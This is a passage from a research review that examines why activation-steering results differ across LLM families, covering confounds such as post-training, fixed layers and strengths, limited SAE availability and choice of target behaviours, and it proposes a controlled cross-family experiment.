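Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also changes the results, and the effect depends on the type of vector. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base versions, especially when built from many heads, while task vectors usually worked the same or worse. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that post-training may spread access to information over more heads, which would help explain why function vectors improved.

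Gemma 2 9B was the only architectural outlier among the models compared. Its developers trained it partly to imitate a larger model, a process called distillation. With the logit lens, its top token already had a probability near 1 in early layers, unlike in the other models. But Gemma 2 also differs in normalisation, training data and vocabulary, so nobody yet knows whether distillation is the cause.

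Many recent models have a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, which might make answers emerge late and all at once. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, which allows a more direct test of this idea. The late jump was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage began. This is evidence against the idea, at least for OLMo.

### Fixed layers and fixed strengths

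Steering every model at the same relative depth could make one look less steerable than another even if they were equally steerable. Raj used the same behaviours, examples and search procedure in four models and found the best layers between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. A study that steered every model at 40% depth would therefore put Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage. The best layer can also change with the concept.

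Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how several such choices can produce a false trend. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris. When they used an unscaled vector, kept the layer and strength fixed, and measured the effect by the probability of the first token, steering seemed to work steadily better as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend.

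At one fixed layer and relative strength, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. When Wu, Zhao and Chen used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, and tested more concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The confidence interval for the trend is wide, so a moderate real increase with size remains possible.

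Scaling and tuning don't remove every difference. In the five largest models tested, the average rise in the log-probability of the target words relative to control words was 22.9 for Gemma-2-27B and between 4.5 and 7.1 for the other four. The search was coarse, so the conclusions rely only on each effect being above zero. The Gemma figure is still large enough to be worth following up.

Raj's results also vary between models after tuning. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.168 in Llama 2, 0.163 in Mistral, 0.088 in Llama 3.1 and 0.081 in Qwen2.5. The two Llamas differ about as much as Llama 2 and Qwen do, so "family" may be too broad a category. However, Raj used one grid of multipliers for all the models and set its scale by the length of the steering vectors. The strongest intervention could therefore have been larger relative to the residual stream in some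 models than in others.

Which side effects a study measures can also favour one model family. In Raj's tests, MMLU was often the limiting benchmark for Llama 3.1, while a common-sense benchmark often was for the other three. A study that measured only MMLU could make Llama 3.1 look unusually fragile.

### SAEs that exist for few models and layers

Comparing SAE features between families is even harder, because training an SAE is expensive and researchers usually rely on SAEs that others have published. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer five Llama and Gemma models at about 60% of their depth, but managed this for only three.

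For Gemma-2-27B, SAEs were available only for layers 10, 22 and 34. The researchers tried layers 22 and 34, then kept layer 22, at 48% depth, because it showed more of the effect under study. For Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE was trained on layer 50, but they added its directions at layer 33 because the results were better there. The Gemma SAEs were trained on base models, but the experiments used post-trained ones. Any difference between the families in this study could reflect the model, the depth, or how well the SAE fits the layer.

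### Behaviours mistaken for families

Studies of different families often test different behaviours as well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, show how much this could matter. They steered a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards 50 behaviours at layer 15. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each target, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of target | Steering | Prompting |
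|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scores for two kinds of target in the same model differ by up to 39 points. If one group steered Qwen towards personality traits and another steered Llama towards public figures, a reader might conclude that Qwen is much easier to steer, even if the difference came from the targets.

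Bas and Novak suggest that this pattern arises because steering can shift a model's tendencies but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. They acknowledge that they used only one model, one layer and one judge. Another layer might work better for public figures, so the table doesn't establish which behaviours are hard to steer in general.

Studies can disagree even about the same model. Two studies used the persona-vectors recipe to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards capital letters. Bas and Novak found that this often did worse than prompting, while Subbiah and colleagues found that capital letters for emphasis were among the styles that worked well. The targets probably differed in detail, and so did the layers. If one group had used Qwen, the disagreement would have looked like a difference between model families.

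### How much of the evidence comes from Gemma-2

*AxBench* uses only Gemma-2 models, as do Yang and colleagues in SteerScope, the broadest comparison of side effects. Much of the work on SAE features relies on Gemma Scope. Papers on new methods also report scores on *AxBench*. For example, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that A-PSR beat prompting on the benchmark at layer 20 of the two Gemma-2 models.

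Gemma-2 is atypical. Its activation lengths vary unusually widely, its early predictions look unlike those of other models, and function vectors did especially badly in its 27-billion-parameter version. Variable lengths should hurt methods that add a fixed vector more than methods that set the strength separately at each token, as A-PSR does. The advantage of per-token methods over difference-in-means vectors and SAE features may therefore be smaller in Llama or Qwen.

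Some conclusions from Gemma-2 seem to carry over to other model families. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, prompting beat the activation methods overall in all three families. How the activation methods rank against each other is less certain.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Raj's study comes closest to a fair comparison of families, but it tests only one unit. A fuller experiment would have the following:

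- **Models:** at least four families, with the base and post-trained version of each model, so that post-training doesn't vary along with family.
- **Behaviours and units:** the same ten or so behaviours in every model, each steered through a whole layer, a few heads, MLP neurons, SAE features and a learned subspace. The SAEs should come from the same training procedure at comparable depths.
- **Tuning:** the same number of trials for every combination, covering all depths where the unit allows it, with strength measured relative to the stream's length.
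- **Scoring:** the same prompts and judge, new questions for the final test, and side effects measured where each edit changes the behaviour by the same amount.
- **Repeats:** several runs with new examples and random seeds, including retrained SAEs.

For someone choosing a unit, the important question is whether the order of the units changes between families. Suppose the experiment finds this much damage at equal effect:

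| Unit | Family A | Family B, first possibility | Family B, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few heads | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Whole layer | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Family B may be more fragile, with attention heads still the better choice in both families, or the better unit may depend on the family. Repeated runs are necessary to distinguish either possibility from noise. If the result of the same edit varied by 0.03 between runs, a single run couldn't establish even which unit works better in family A.

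Researchers could begin with a fixed layer and an unscaled intervention strength, then correct one choice at a time. If the gap between families closes once each model has its own best layer, the fixed layer was probably the cause. If the gap remains after every correction but disappears when they compare base models, post-training is the more likely explanation.

The compute required would be considerable but not prohibitive. Eight models, ten behaviours, five units and three repeats make 1,200 searches. Robertson and colleagues' 50-trial searches took about four hours each. At that rate, the searches would take 4,800 hours, or roughly a week on 30 machines, plus the time to train the SAEs. For comparison, Da Silva and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU-hours on function vectors alone.

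Even this experiment couldn't show which part of a model's design causes a real difference. That would require training pairs of models that differ in only one respect, such as where normalisation is placed or whether distillation is used, and repeating the comparison on each pair.
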